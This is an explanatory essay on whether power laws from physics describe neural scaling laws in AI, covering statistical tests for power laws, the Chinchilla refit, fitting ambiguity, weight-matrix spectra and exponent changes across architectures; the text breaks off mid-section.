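# Do Physics Power Laws Apply to AI? The Statistical and Conceptual Critiques

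## What is a power law, and why are many reported ones doubted?

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, written y = a·x^(-k). The exponent k sets how fast y changes as x grows, and the coefficient a scales y without changing the exponent. Scientists have reported power laws in gravity, earthquakes, city populations and animal metabolism. AI researchers also report that a language model's error falls roughly as a power law with increases in model size, training data or the computing power used for training. They call the fitted curves neural scaling laws, and some of their vocabulary comes from physics.

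If y = a·x^(−k), with a = 100 and k = 0.5, then y is 100 at x = 1, 10 at x = 100, and 1 at x = 10,000. Every hundredfold rise in x divides y by ten, from any starting point. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − k·log x, so a pure power law is a straight line with slope −k on a log-log plot, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. Doubling a raises the line without changing its slope, but adding a constant to y bends it. If every y goes up by 1, the values become 101, 11 and 2, and the second hundredfold step divides y by only 5.5.

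### Two kinds of power law

The term "power law" covers two different things, as Michael Stumpf of Imperial College London and Mason Porter of the University of Oxford noted in *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (*Science*, February 2012).

One kind of power law is a probability distribution, which gives how often each size of a thing occurs. Small earthquakes, for example, are common and large ones are rare, with the frequency falling roughly as a power of the size. Such a law usually holds only in the tail, above some minimum size x_min. The tail is "heavy", meaning that extreme cases occur far more often than under a bell curve. The physicist Newman illustrates the difference in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

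The other is a relation between two measured variables. In work on allometric scaling, biologists plot an animal's metabolic rate against its body mass and fit a power of about 3/4, so that an animal 10,000 times as heavy burns about 1,000 times as much energy. Each animal supplies a pair of numbers, and nobody counts how often a given mass occurs. Newman excludes such relations from his review in a footnote that mentions allometry and the inverse-square law of gravity. Much of the statistical criticism of power laws also concerns only distributions.

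### Why physicists value them

Much of physicists' interest in power laws comes from phase transitions. Newman explains the idea with a grid whose squares are each coloured at random with probability p. At low p, the coloured squares form small clusters whose average size does not depend on the size of the grid. At high p, nearly all of them join into one cluster that spans the grid. The critical point lies in between, at p ≈ 0.5927, where the average cluster size grows without limit as the grid grows. The average cluster size gives the system a natural scale everywhere except at this point. Without that scale, redrawing the grid with coarser squares does not change the pattern of large clusters. Multiplying a cluster size s by a factor b then multiplies its probability by a factor that depends only on b: P(bs) = g(b)·P(s). Power laws are the only distributions that satisfy this equation,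 which is why physicists call them "scale-free".

Magnets behave similarly. As a magnet approaches its critical temperature, the correlation length, which is the distance over which its atoms' magnetic directions stay related, goes to infinity. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) explains the renormalization group, the method that makes this argument precise by repeatedly summing over the finest details and rescaling what remains. After many repetitions the microscopic details no longer matter, which is why different materials can have the same exponents. For example, a fluid at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable has the same exponents as certain magnets at the temperature where their magnetism vanishes. Physicists call a set of systems that share exponents in this way a universality class.

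That success has encouraged a wider hope that systems following the same power law have something in common in their dynamics. Johnston's *Pondering the power law* gives the example of earthquakes and measles outbreaks. But although critical points produce power laws, a power law does not show that a system is at a critical point. Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, mocks this inference in his lecture slides as "power law ⇒ critical ⇒ cool" and calls it wrong. A system usually needs very precise tuning to be at a critical point, and many other processes produce power laws.

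### The form of the neural scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) compares its fitted relations to the ideal gas law, which holds for a gas almost regardless of what its molecules are. The paper anticipates a "statistical mechanics" from which the relations would follow, but acknowledges that nobody yet knew which results were universal and which depended on the structure of natural language.

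The most familiar equation comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. For a language model, it measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. E is the irreducible loss, the value the fitted loss approaches as N and D grow, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the inherent unpredictability of text. The term A/N^α is the loss added because the model has a finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added because its training is finite. A and B are coefficients, and α and β are exponents.

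Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the equation to data recovered from one of the original plots and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the equation predicts a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53, for a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens. Using ten times as many parameters on the same data reduces the middle term from 0.36 to 0.16 and the total to about 2.33.

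So the total loss does not follow a power law. Subtracting E leaves the reducible loss, which is a sum of two power laws, one in N and one in D. The equation describes a relation between variables, like that between metabolic rate and body mass, and each training run supplies one set of values for N, D and L. It does not describe a heavy tail of rare events or imply a critical point.

### Stumpf and Porter's argument

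The 2012 article proposes a series of tests. The easiest to pass is a rule of thumb that a candidate power law should look roughly straight on a log-log plot over at least two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, on both axes. Stumpf and Porter think this test alone rules out nearly all the power laws reported in biological networks. It applies to relations as well as distributions, and it poses a problem for language models, whose losses in Hoffmann's plot range only from about 2 to 5.

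The next step is a formal statistical test, because people see straight lines too readily. Stumpf and Porter cite a study that reported a power law in the number of interaction partners of yeast proteins, and a careful reanalysis that refuted it. They report that the "overwhelming majority" of the many power laws tested failed.

A power law that passes statistical tests still needs a mechanism, because many different processes can produce the same exponent. Newman gives the example of the statistician Udny Yule's 1925 model of how plant genera gain species. Each species is equally likely to split, so large genera grow faster. With about three species per genus, the model predicts an exponent of 2.5 for the distribution of genus sizes, and the measured value is 2.5 ± 0.1. Yet Newman thinks the match is probably luck, because the model leaves out extinction. If an exponent can agree that well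 with a doubtful mechanism, agreement between two exponents is weak evidence of a shared cause. Stumpf and Porter want researchers without a mechanism to report the fit neutrally and not claim universality. This objection applies fully to neural scaling laws.

Adding up many independent quantities of ordinary spread gives a bell curve, by the central limit theorem, and nobody finds that remarkable. Stumpf and Porter also argue that adding up heavy-tailed quantities gives power laws in the same way, so a mixture of unrelated things can produce one for no specific reason. Cook quotes a similar remark by the network researcher David Alderson, who ties it to data of high or infinite variance. Strictly, the variance has to be infinite. Sums of lognormal quantities, which have heavy tails but finite variance, still tend to a bell curve, so the article puts the point too broadly. In any case, the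 argument is about distributions and has no direct counterpart for a curve of loss against model size.

Finally, Stumpf and Porter ask what new insight a power law brings, even when its statistics are sound, a mechanism explains it and ample data support it. They believe such insights are rare.

A chart in the article plots several reported power laws by statistical support on one axis and "mechanistic sophistication" on the other. The second axis records the authors' opinion. The blog post *Save Zipf's Law (new anti-credulous-power-law article)* agreed with the article but ridiculed the chart for this. It also objected that the chart placed Zipf's law, the power law of word frequencies, too low on mechanism, even though a statistical explanation had existed since 1955.

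Allometric scaling is the one "genuinely good" case on the chart. Stumpf and Porter praise its sound theory, which derives the exponent from the branching networks that carry nutrients through a body, and its data, which range from bacteria to whales. It is also the case most like a neural scaling law, so its later history is relevant to AI.

Doubts about Max Kleiber's 3/4 law of metabolic scaling began before 2012 and have continued since. The original law rested on 13 measurements that lay close to a straight line. Painter (2005), in *Data from necropsy studies and in vitro tissue studies*, examined two collections of 391 and 619 mammal species and found that the line curves, with a slope that increases with body mass. According to *The relationship between body mass and field metabolic rate*, Kolokotrones and colleagues confirmed significant curvature in mammals, which explained why studies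 of small animals had found slopes near 2/3 while studies of large ones had found slopes near 3/4. Li and Wang (2019), in *Enzymatic origin and various curvatures of metabolic scaling in microbes*, argue that growing microbes usually show curves and that a straight line is a special case. According to *Dinosaur Metabolism and the Allometry of Maximum Growth Rate*, most recent studies find that the exponent varies with the group of animals and the data set. These findings weaken the claim that there is one exact exponent, and the theory meant to derive it, but even *Variable metabolic scaling breaks the law* acknowledges that body size often predicts metabolic rate with remarkable accuracy.

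### The test of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

Stumpf and Porter rely mainly on Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) for the claim that most power laws fail. Their paper, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, gives a procedure for analysing distributions and applies it to 24 data sets that others had thought might follow power laws.

The procedure first estimates the exponent. Researchers had usually done this by drawing a histogram on logarithmic axes and fitting a straight line by least squares. On 10,000 artificial data points with a true exponent of 2.5, one version of that method gave 1.39. Clauset and colleagues instead use maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. For n continuous observations x_i above x_min, the estimate is k = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min), which gave 2.50 on the same artificial data.

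That formula needs a value for x_min, the point where the tail begins. Setting it too low lets data that follow no power law distort the exponent, while setting it too high discards good data. The procedure fits a curve for each possible value and keeps the value whose curve is closest to the data, as measured by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic).

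Fitting a power law to any data set will yield some exponent, so the next step is to test whether the fit is plausible. A computer generates a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each one, and measures the distance between each data set and its own best fit. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets for which this distance is larger than it is for the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or below. A higher value means only that the test has not ruled out a power law, and with about 100 observations even data from an exponential distribution can pass.

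The last step is to compare the power law with alternatives using a likelihood ratio, which shows which of two distributions makes the data more probable and whether the difference could be due to chance. The hardest alternative to rule out is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. On a log-log plot the lognormal is a parabola, and a short enough piece of a wide parabola looks straight, as a power law does. Another is a power law with an exponential cut-off, which multiplies x^(-k) by e^(-x/c). This factor has little effect well below the size c, but at ten times c it makes an event about 22,000 times rarer than under the pure power law.

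The verdicts came out as follows.

| Support for the power law | Data sets | Passed the p-value test | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: no rival is plausible | 1 | 1 | word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate: rivals are also plausible | 10 | 10 | city populations, war deaths, citations |
| Only with a cut-off | 10 | 6 | solar flares, surnames; earthquakes and forest fires (both failed) |
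| None | 3 | 0 | personal wealth, sizes of web downloads |

Seventeen of the 24 data sets passed the p-value test and seven failed, including the Californian earthquakes. Counting the cut-off cases as failures of the pure power law raises the number of failures to 13, which is still only a bare majority and not Stumpf and Porter's "overwhelming majority". Their phrase fits these results only if a power law fails whenever some rival remains plausible. By that standard 23 of the 24 fail, but it is a demanding standard and their article does not state it.

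The economist Robin Hanson discussed the mismatch in *Rah Power Laws*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. By his count, only three of 25 data sets (there were actually 24) had less than moderate support, and no specific alternative did significantly better in any of the three. He called this resounding support for power laws and went on to worry about catastrophic wars and solar flares. Shalizi, who had welcomed the *Science* article in Three-Toed Sloth's *Power Law News* (2012), answered two days later in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012). He pointed to the seven outright rejections and to the single data set in which the test could exclude a lognormal. His main complaint was that Hanson had counted the cut-off cases as successes, even though a cut-off suppresses the mega-disasters Hanson feared. Hanson accepted that cut-offs reduce the worst-case fears. He was right that the study does not show wholesale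 failure, but his tally of three depends on treating power laws with and without a cut-off as the same, although their tails differ.

The procedure cannot be applied unchanged to a neural scaling law, because it needs many draws from one distribution and a scaling study has a few hundred training runs at sizes the researchers chose. Researchers can still compare a scaling law with rival curves, which matters here, as in the dispute over disasters, because curves that agree within the data can diverge widely beyond them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) made such a comparison on 245 of Hoffmann's runs and concluded that flexible regressions with no built-in power law were a better choice for predictive fit than the equation above. *Skaling* (2026) kept the power laws but linked the effects of N and D, and its variant extrapolated better than the original in most tests.

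## Does a straight line on a log-log plot show that AI follows a power law?

Researchers often present neural scaling laws as straight lines on log-log plots. The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted does not give a straight line, however, because the loss levels off towards the irreducible loss E. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It takes the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained and assumes unlimited training data, so that the data term disappears:

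L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478

| Parameters N | Loss L | Reducible loss L − E | Log-log slope of L over the next tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 2.61 | 0.796 | 0.080 |
| 10^9 | 2.17 | 0.357 | 0.041 |
| 10^10 | 1.98 | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| 10^11 | 1.89 | 0.072 | |

The true exponent is 0.348 throughout, but the apparent slope is less than a quarter of that in the first step and halves with each step after it. The best straight line through the four points has a slope of about 0.046 and comes within about 4% of every point, so it looks like a fair fit on a small plot. At 10^12 parameters, one step beyond the data, that line predicts a loss of 1.64, well below the floor of 1.82.

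The same thing happens with real models. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits six models from the Pythia series with and without E. Leaving E out nearly halves the exponent and makes the mean squared error almost ten times larger. If the standard equation is right, a log-log plot of the total loss should curve, so a line that stayed straight over a long range would be evidence against the equation.

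Plotting the reducible loss should restore the straight line, but nobody can observe E directly. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03. Raising E by that amount changes the slope of the last step in the table from 0.35 to 0.49, and lowering it by as much changes the slope to 0.27. An analyst can also choose E to make the points line up, so the resulting straight line is weak evidence for a power law.

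### How much range is enough?

Under Stumpf and Porter's rule of thumb, a power law should appear as a straight line over a factor of 100 on both axes. A language model's total loss cannot span that range, because even random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, only six times the irreducible loss. The reducible loss could in principle, but with an exponent of 0.348, a hundredfold drop requires increasing the parameter count N by nearly six orders of magnitude. The parameter term shrinks less than sevenfold between the smallest and largest of Hoffmann's models.

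The rule should not apply equally to every relation. If the form of the curve is known and the measurements have little noise, a short range can fix an exponent precisely. For example, if x differs tenfold between two points and each value of y is accurate to 1%, the exponent is accurate to about 0.01. A short range is much worse for distinguishing a power law from other curves that bend slowly. The rule therefore matters for claims that the relation is a power law and for forecasts far beyond the data, but much less for a summary of how loss changes within the measured range.

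### What taking logarithms does to the errors

A common way to fit a power law is to take logarithms and run an ordinary linear regression. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed scaling-law papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that many do this. They advise against it because the logarithm exaggerates errors at small values. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) choose squared logarithmic errors because logarithms measure relative error. Predicting 1.0 when the truth is 0.99 then counts the same as predicting 0.1 when the truth is 0.099.

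Which of them is right depends on the noise. Taking logarithms weights all points fairly if the scatter grows in proportion to the quantity, but gives the smallest values too much influence if the scatter has the same absolute size everywhere. In the table above, an error of 0.01 is 1.3% of the reducible loss at 10^8 parameters and 14% at 10^11. After squaring, the second error counts about 120 times as much as the first. A straight-line fit to the reducible loss has this problem, but Hoffmann's procedure largely avoids it because it takes the logarithm of the total loss, for which the ratio is only about two.

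Even a careful fit can pick the wrong exponent. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model and tracked its error rate on a recognition task as it saw more examples. The points fell on a straight line on a log-log plot. Curves that level off at a minimum error rate, with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40, fit the points up to 500 million examples almost equally well. An exponent of 0.24 fit those points best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion examples.

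### The Chinchilla replication

Hoffmann and colleagues used their equation to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the model size and D is the amount of data. For a fixed C, the N that minimises the loss grows as C^a, where a = β/(α+β), and the best D grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5 and N and D should grow at the same rate. The paper's fit put a between 0.454 and 0.455.

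Besiroglu and colleagues doubted that a few hundred training runs could give such precision. They recovered the data from the positions and colours of the points in a published plot, and fitted the equation to 240 runs. They estimated β at 0.37, compared with the published 0.28. Their estimate of a was 0.51, with an interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the original. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require about 600,000 runs.

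The cause was that the fitting program stopped too soon. It adjusts the constants until further changes bring almost no improvement, and Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made each improvement look smaller. The program also stopped early when the team repeated the fit on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and the interval came out far too narrow. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation. Rounding made the published equation even less accurate, because shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

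The refit also has a weakness, because its exponent depends heavily on five runs that it leaves out. These runs, about 2% of the total, used fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses. Including them raises β from 0.37 to 0.45, a shift as large as the one the original error caused.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, rechecked the interval with software that reads coordinates from a figure's drawing instructions. From 115 of Hoffmann's runs, they estimated *a* at near 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. This rules out careless tracing as the source of the wide interval, although both reanalyses use data from Hoffmann's original experiments.

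The corrected constants support Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to increase model size and data at about the same rate. These constants also imply training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for their own 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla. The faulty constants implied about 70, which contradicted the paper's two other methods. The advice is less certain at large scale. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

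### How the analyst's choices change the result

Outsiders found the software error because they could reconstruct the data and knew how the curve had been fitted. Papers often don't provide enough information for this kind of check. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 gave a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 shared their analysis code. Most of the papers that stated the number of data points behind each fit used fewer than 50, and one used only four.

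Li and colleagues then refitted three collections of training runs, changing one choice at a time. Several choices moved the answer substantially:

- **Range of runs.** Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimum below 18 at large budgets. Using only runs with at least 22 gave an optimum above 22.
- **Starting point.** On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that began from Hoffmann's published constants ended almost where it began, even though a wider search found a better fit.
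- **Learning rate.** This setting controls how far each training step changes the model. Using one fixed value for all model sizes, instead of the best value for each, changed the fitted law dramatically.

The best-known disagreement in the field shows how such choices can affect results. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, for a given amount of compute C, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer following them would use a model about 29 times larger and 3.5 times as much data. A developer following Hoffmann would increase both about tenfold.

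Much of the gap comes from how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so leaving them out stretches the horizontal axis unevenly and changes the slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reproduces the effect with networks only two layers deep. When the embeddings are counted, model and data grow at nearly equal rates. When they are left out, the exponent for model size is 0.74, close to Kaplan's. Li and colleagues also cite Porian and colleagues, who traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule and other training settings. The exponent therefore reflects the experimental set-up, including the definition of N, as well as the networks themselves.

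### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Even if the analyst makes all these choices well, the data may not determine the curve. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs, including Hoffmann's and the one behind Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the usual five-constant equation by the standard method, which starts a local search from each point on a grid and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest training run, the most and least optimistic fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. The search for extremes was not exhaustive, so the true spread is at least this wide.

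Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the smallest possible, and finer grids usually narrowed the spread. But better optimisation does not always remove it. Mlodozeniec and Frei also generated ten artificial data points, with 2% noise, from a power law whose exponent changes partway from 0.47 to 0.33. Two single power laws with a floor came within 1% of the smallest possible fitting error, although neither had the form of the curve that produced the data. Their compute requirements differed 75-fold at 300 times the range.

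Compute ratios make the disagreement look larger than loss ratios do. With Besiroglu's exponents, reducible loss is roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.18 when model size and data grow in the best proportion, so a 14-fold difference in compute corresponds to a 1.6-fold difference in reducible loss, and a 146-fold difference to a 2.4-fold one. But compute is the relevant unit for a company deciding whether to pay for a training run.

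Mlodozeniec and Frei's remedy is a fitting method that comes with a proof of how good its answer is. For a law with one input x, they rewrite the equation as L = E + K·r^s, where r = e^(−α), s = ln(x/x_min), x_min is the smallest x in the data, and K is the size of the power-law term at x_min. In this form, raising E, K or r never lowers the predicted loss at any data point.

The algorithm then works with "boxes", each a range of values for every constant. The lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest loss that any fit inside it can predict. If a measured loss lies outside those limits, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer limit. Combining these minimum errors gives a lower bound on the fitting error of every fit in the box. The algorithm discards the box if this bound is higher than the error of the best fit found so far, and otherwise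 splits it in two and repeats. It stops when the best fit is provably within a chosen tolerance of the optimum.

A related search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all nearly optimal fits, so a researcher can report a range instead of a single curve. For an equation with three constants, certifying each end of the range took less than a minute. For the five-constant equation, there was not enough compute to certify forecast ranges at tight tolerances, so the figures of 14 and 146 come from an ordinary search. The method also assumes the equation has the right form and ignores random variation between training runs.

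### Power laws against other curves

The power law may still be a good description. The best direct evidence for it comes from *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, which compares it with an exponential decay, a + b·e^(−cx). Both curves have three constants, including a floor, so the comparison is fair. For two-layer networks trained on ordinary text, the power law's mean squared error was about 11 times smaller as model size varied and 53 times smaller as data varied. Across all its experiments, including some on artificial data, the paper reports that the error was 5 to 100 times smaller for model size, with one exception, and 50 to 100 times smaller for data. However, the individual errors it lists for data imply a wider range, from about 24 to 390 times.

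These results count strongly against an exponential. But an exponential is an easy rival to beat, because it drops quickly around one scale and is almost flat after that. The comparison does not include curves that bend more gently:

- a power law whose exponent changes at some scale, as in Mlodozeniec and Frei's artificial example;
- a parabola on the log-log plot, the counterpart of the lognormal that is so hard to rule out for distributions;
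- a stretched exponential, which replaces x in the exponential by a power of x;
- the S-shaped curve of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which starts at the error rate of random guessing and becomes a power law only at large x.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the last of these on about 90 vision and language tasks. It generally extrapolated better than three simpler forms, including a power law with a floor. This result supports a power law at large scale but not across the whole curve.

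Hoffmann's data also provide evidence against a single exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fits each model size separately and finds that the exponent for data mostly varies between about 0.3 and 0.6. The separate fits have about one-sixth of the single equation's mean squared error, although they use many more constants.

### The weights of a trained network

Researchers do claim power-law distributions for eigenvalues computed from a neural network's weight matrices, so the tests of Clauset and colleagues apply more directly there. These matrices connect one layer to the next and hold most of the network's parameters. Each matrix W has a set of singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. Their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. A large layer has hundreds or thousands of these eigenvalues, enough to ask whether their distribution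 has a power-law tail.

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, argued that a straight line does show a power law. They reported that nearly all the exponents fitted to the networks' layers lay between 2 and 5, and took this as a sign of a universal mechanism like those in statistical physics, though they could not identify it. They also averaged the exponents of each network's layers, weighting each by the logarithm of the layer's largest eigenvalue. This score, computed without any test images, correlated well with test accuracy across more than 50 image-recognition networks of 15 architectures. However, a range from 2 to 5 is a much looser universality than in physics, where fluids and magnets share the same exponents.

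Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested whether the tails of weight-matrix spectra follow a power law. They first used the Hill estimator, which measures the local slope of the tail and should stay level if it does. The estimate did not level off in three of four networks. In the fourth, VGG19, the exponent was about one over part of the tail and about two at the largest values. VGG19 passed Clauset's test with a p-value of 0.059, just above the paper's threshold but below the 0.1 that Clauset and colleagues require, and a power law with a cut-off fitted it better. The test rejected a power law in six of eight further cases.

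These p-values may be unreliable because Clauset's test assumes independent observations, and Thamm and colleagues show that the spacings between singular values follow a formula from random matrix theory in which neighbouring values repel each other. The absence of a plateau is still a problem for the claim of a single exponent. Thamm and colleagues conclude that the fitted exponent is a heuristic tool for comparing spectra, not a real property of the tail. Martin and Mahoney's correlation can still hold, since a fitted exponent can summarise the shape of a distribution and predict accuracy even if the distribution is not a power law.

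Martin and Hinrichs (2025) defend the power-law account in *SETOL*. They maintain that the eigenvalues of well-trained layers fit power laws, and associate an exponent of 2 with ideal learning and with a boundary between generalisation and overfitting. They derive their measures of layer quality from statistical mechanics and random matrix theory, and report good agreement with experiments on a small three-layer network. Such a theory could supply the mechanism that Stumpf and Porter ask for, but it would not by itself show that the spectra for which Thamm and colleagues rejected power-law tails do have them.

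## Do exponents stay the same across architectures, and do they define universality classes?

If AI has anything like the universality classes of physics, changing a network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) should change its coefficient but not its exponent. Many researchers have thought this is roughly true. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) as finding that exponents change little across architectures or optimizers (the rules that adjust a network's parameters). Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, call this the conventional wisdom, but both groups report exceptions.

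A compute multiplier is how many times as much compute one training method needs as another to reach the same loss. The multiplier is the same at every scale if a new method improves only the coefficient, but it grows with the compute budget if the method improves the exponent.

### From LSTMs to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that processes tokens one at a time and keeps a running summary of them. They trained very small models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

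The gap widened as the target loss fell. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The fitted compute exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also built an old-style transformer by undoing four later improvements, including changes to normalisation and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, and they concluded that the improvements had almost no effect on scaling.

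The LSTM result is the clearest evidence against the older view, but the comparison was not entirely even. The transformers became deeper as they became wider, while the LSTM always had one layer. Adding a second layer to the LSTM made it perform worse and lowered its exponent. Researchers also know much less about how to scale LSTMs than transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might shrink the gap or change the slope. Forecasts also depend heavily on the exponents. The team estimates a total efficiency gain over the LSTM of 3,360 times at 2023 compute levels, but making the exponent gap 25% smaller or larger changes that estimate to 485 or 35,860 times, respectively.

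### Growing a transformer during training

Chen and colleagues modified the standard transformer, which passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. They divided the stack into three parts and used two versions of the middle part, one after the other. Partway through training, they duplicated these to make four, then trained the copies separately. They also added a "boundary operator", which rescales the network's internal state before each version of the middle part and before the final part, and adds back the output of the first part.

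They tuned each design separately and trained it at a series of sizes, using between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOPs (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute). Over that range, the compute multiplier of the full design, which combines growth with the boundary operator, rose from 1.30 to 1.55. The multiplier for growth alone, measured against a model that already had the operator and two middle parts, rose from 1.09 to 1.16.

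These figures imply a small change in the exponent. Suppose the standard transformer's reducible loss is a·C^(−γ_A) and the new design's is b·C^(−γ_B). They reach the same loss when

a·C_A^(−γ_A) = b·C_B^(−γ_B)

C_B grows as C_A^(γ_A/γ_B), so the multiplier C_A/C_B grows as C_A^(1 − γ_A/γ_B). The multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55, a factor of 1.19, while compute rose by a factor of 100. That makes γ_A/γ_B about 0.962, so γ_B is only about 4% larger than γ_A.

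| Change to the standard transformer | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs | Implied increase in exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layers only | 1.08 | 1.08 | none |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.4% |
| Operator and two middle parts | 1.19 | 1.34 | 2.6% |
| Operator and growth from two to four | 1.30 | 1.55 | 4.0% |

Chen and colleagues fitted all their runs and found exponents of 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the full design, a difference of 4.9%. On a second collection of web text, the difference was 4.7%. The estimate from the two endpoints is therefore about right, though slightly low.

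A difference of 4% to 5% is about the same as the 4.5% difference between the exponents of Gundlach's old and modern transformers (0.089 and 0.093). One group treats a gap of this size as negligible, while the other presents it as a break with conventional wisdom. Whether the gap matters depends on how far it persists as compute grows. Chen and colleagues project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs.

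They tested the forecast by training a grown model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. This is good evidence that the grown design keeps improving, but weaker evidence that its lead over standard transformers keeps widening. The standard transformers were only trained up to about 10^20 FLOPs, so the claimed multiplier of 1.8 at the larger scale relies on an extrapolated curve.

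### How firm is the gain in the exponent?

The multipliers inside the measured range come from comparing losses directly, so they do not depend on the irreducible loss, but interpreting their rise as a better exponent does. Chen and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss from the standard transformer and used that value for every design. This is reasonable if the irreducible loss reflects only the unpredictability of text. But if the new design's loss levels off at a slightly lower value, its exponent will seem larger than it is. An irreducible loss lower by about 5% of the reducible loss would be enough to produce the whole effect. With a reducible loss near 1, that difference is 0.05, not far above the standard error of 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues found for the irreducible loss in Hoffmann's data.

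The range is also short. With an exponent of 0.111, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the reducible loss by a factor of only 1.67.

Training settings can create or hide an exponent gain. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with settings tuned for the standard transformer, its advantage stopped growing with scale. Using the same learning rate at every size hurt the standard transformer most, which exaggerated the gains of the new designs. When they increased only the width, the boundary operator improved the coefficient but not the exponent. The exponent therefore depends on the training recipe and how the model is enlarged, as well as on the architecture.

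### A proposed class with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, defend a strong version of the older view. They propose that current language models form a universality class, with exponents that three general mechanisms fix:

- The loss falls with training time to the power of 1/3. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the predictions become more certain, the signal for further improvement weakens in a way that gives this exponent.
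- The loss falls in inverse proportion to width, the number of values that represent each token inside the network. Networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere.
- The loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, because many layers make similar corrections and average out one another's errors.

Written out, with τ for training time (the learning rate added up over all steps), m for width and ℓ for depth, the formula is

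L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Data and architecture can change the coefficients but not the exponents.

The familiar scaling laws then follow. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters N, the sum c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ is smallest when the width term is twice the depth term, so the best ratio of width to depth is constant. N then grows as m³, and both terms fall as N^(−1/3). If each training step uses new text, the amount of data D grows roughly in proportion to τ, so the time term falls as D^(−1/3). Since compute C is about 6ND and the two exponents are equal, the best N and D both grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

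Liu and Gore compared the formula with three families of models. They mostly fixed the exponents in advance, which shows that the formula can describe the data but does not test the exponents. The checks with free exponents are more informative:

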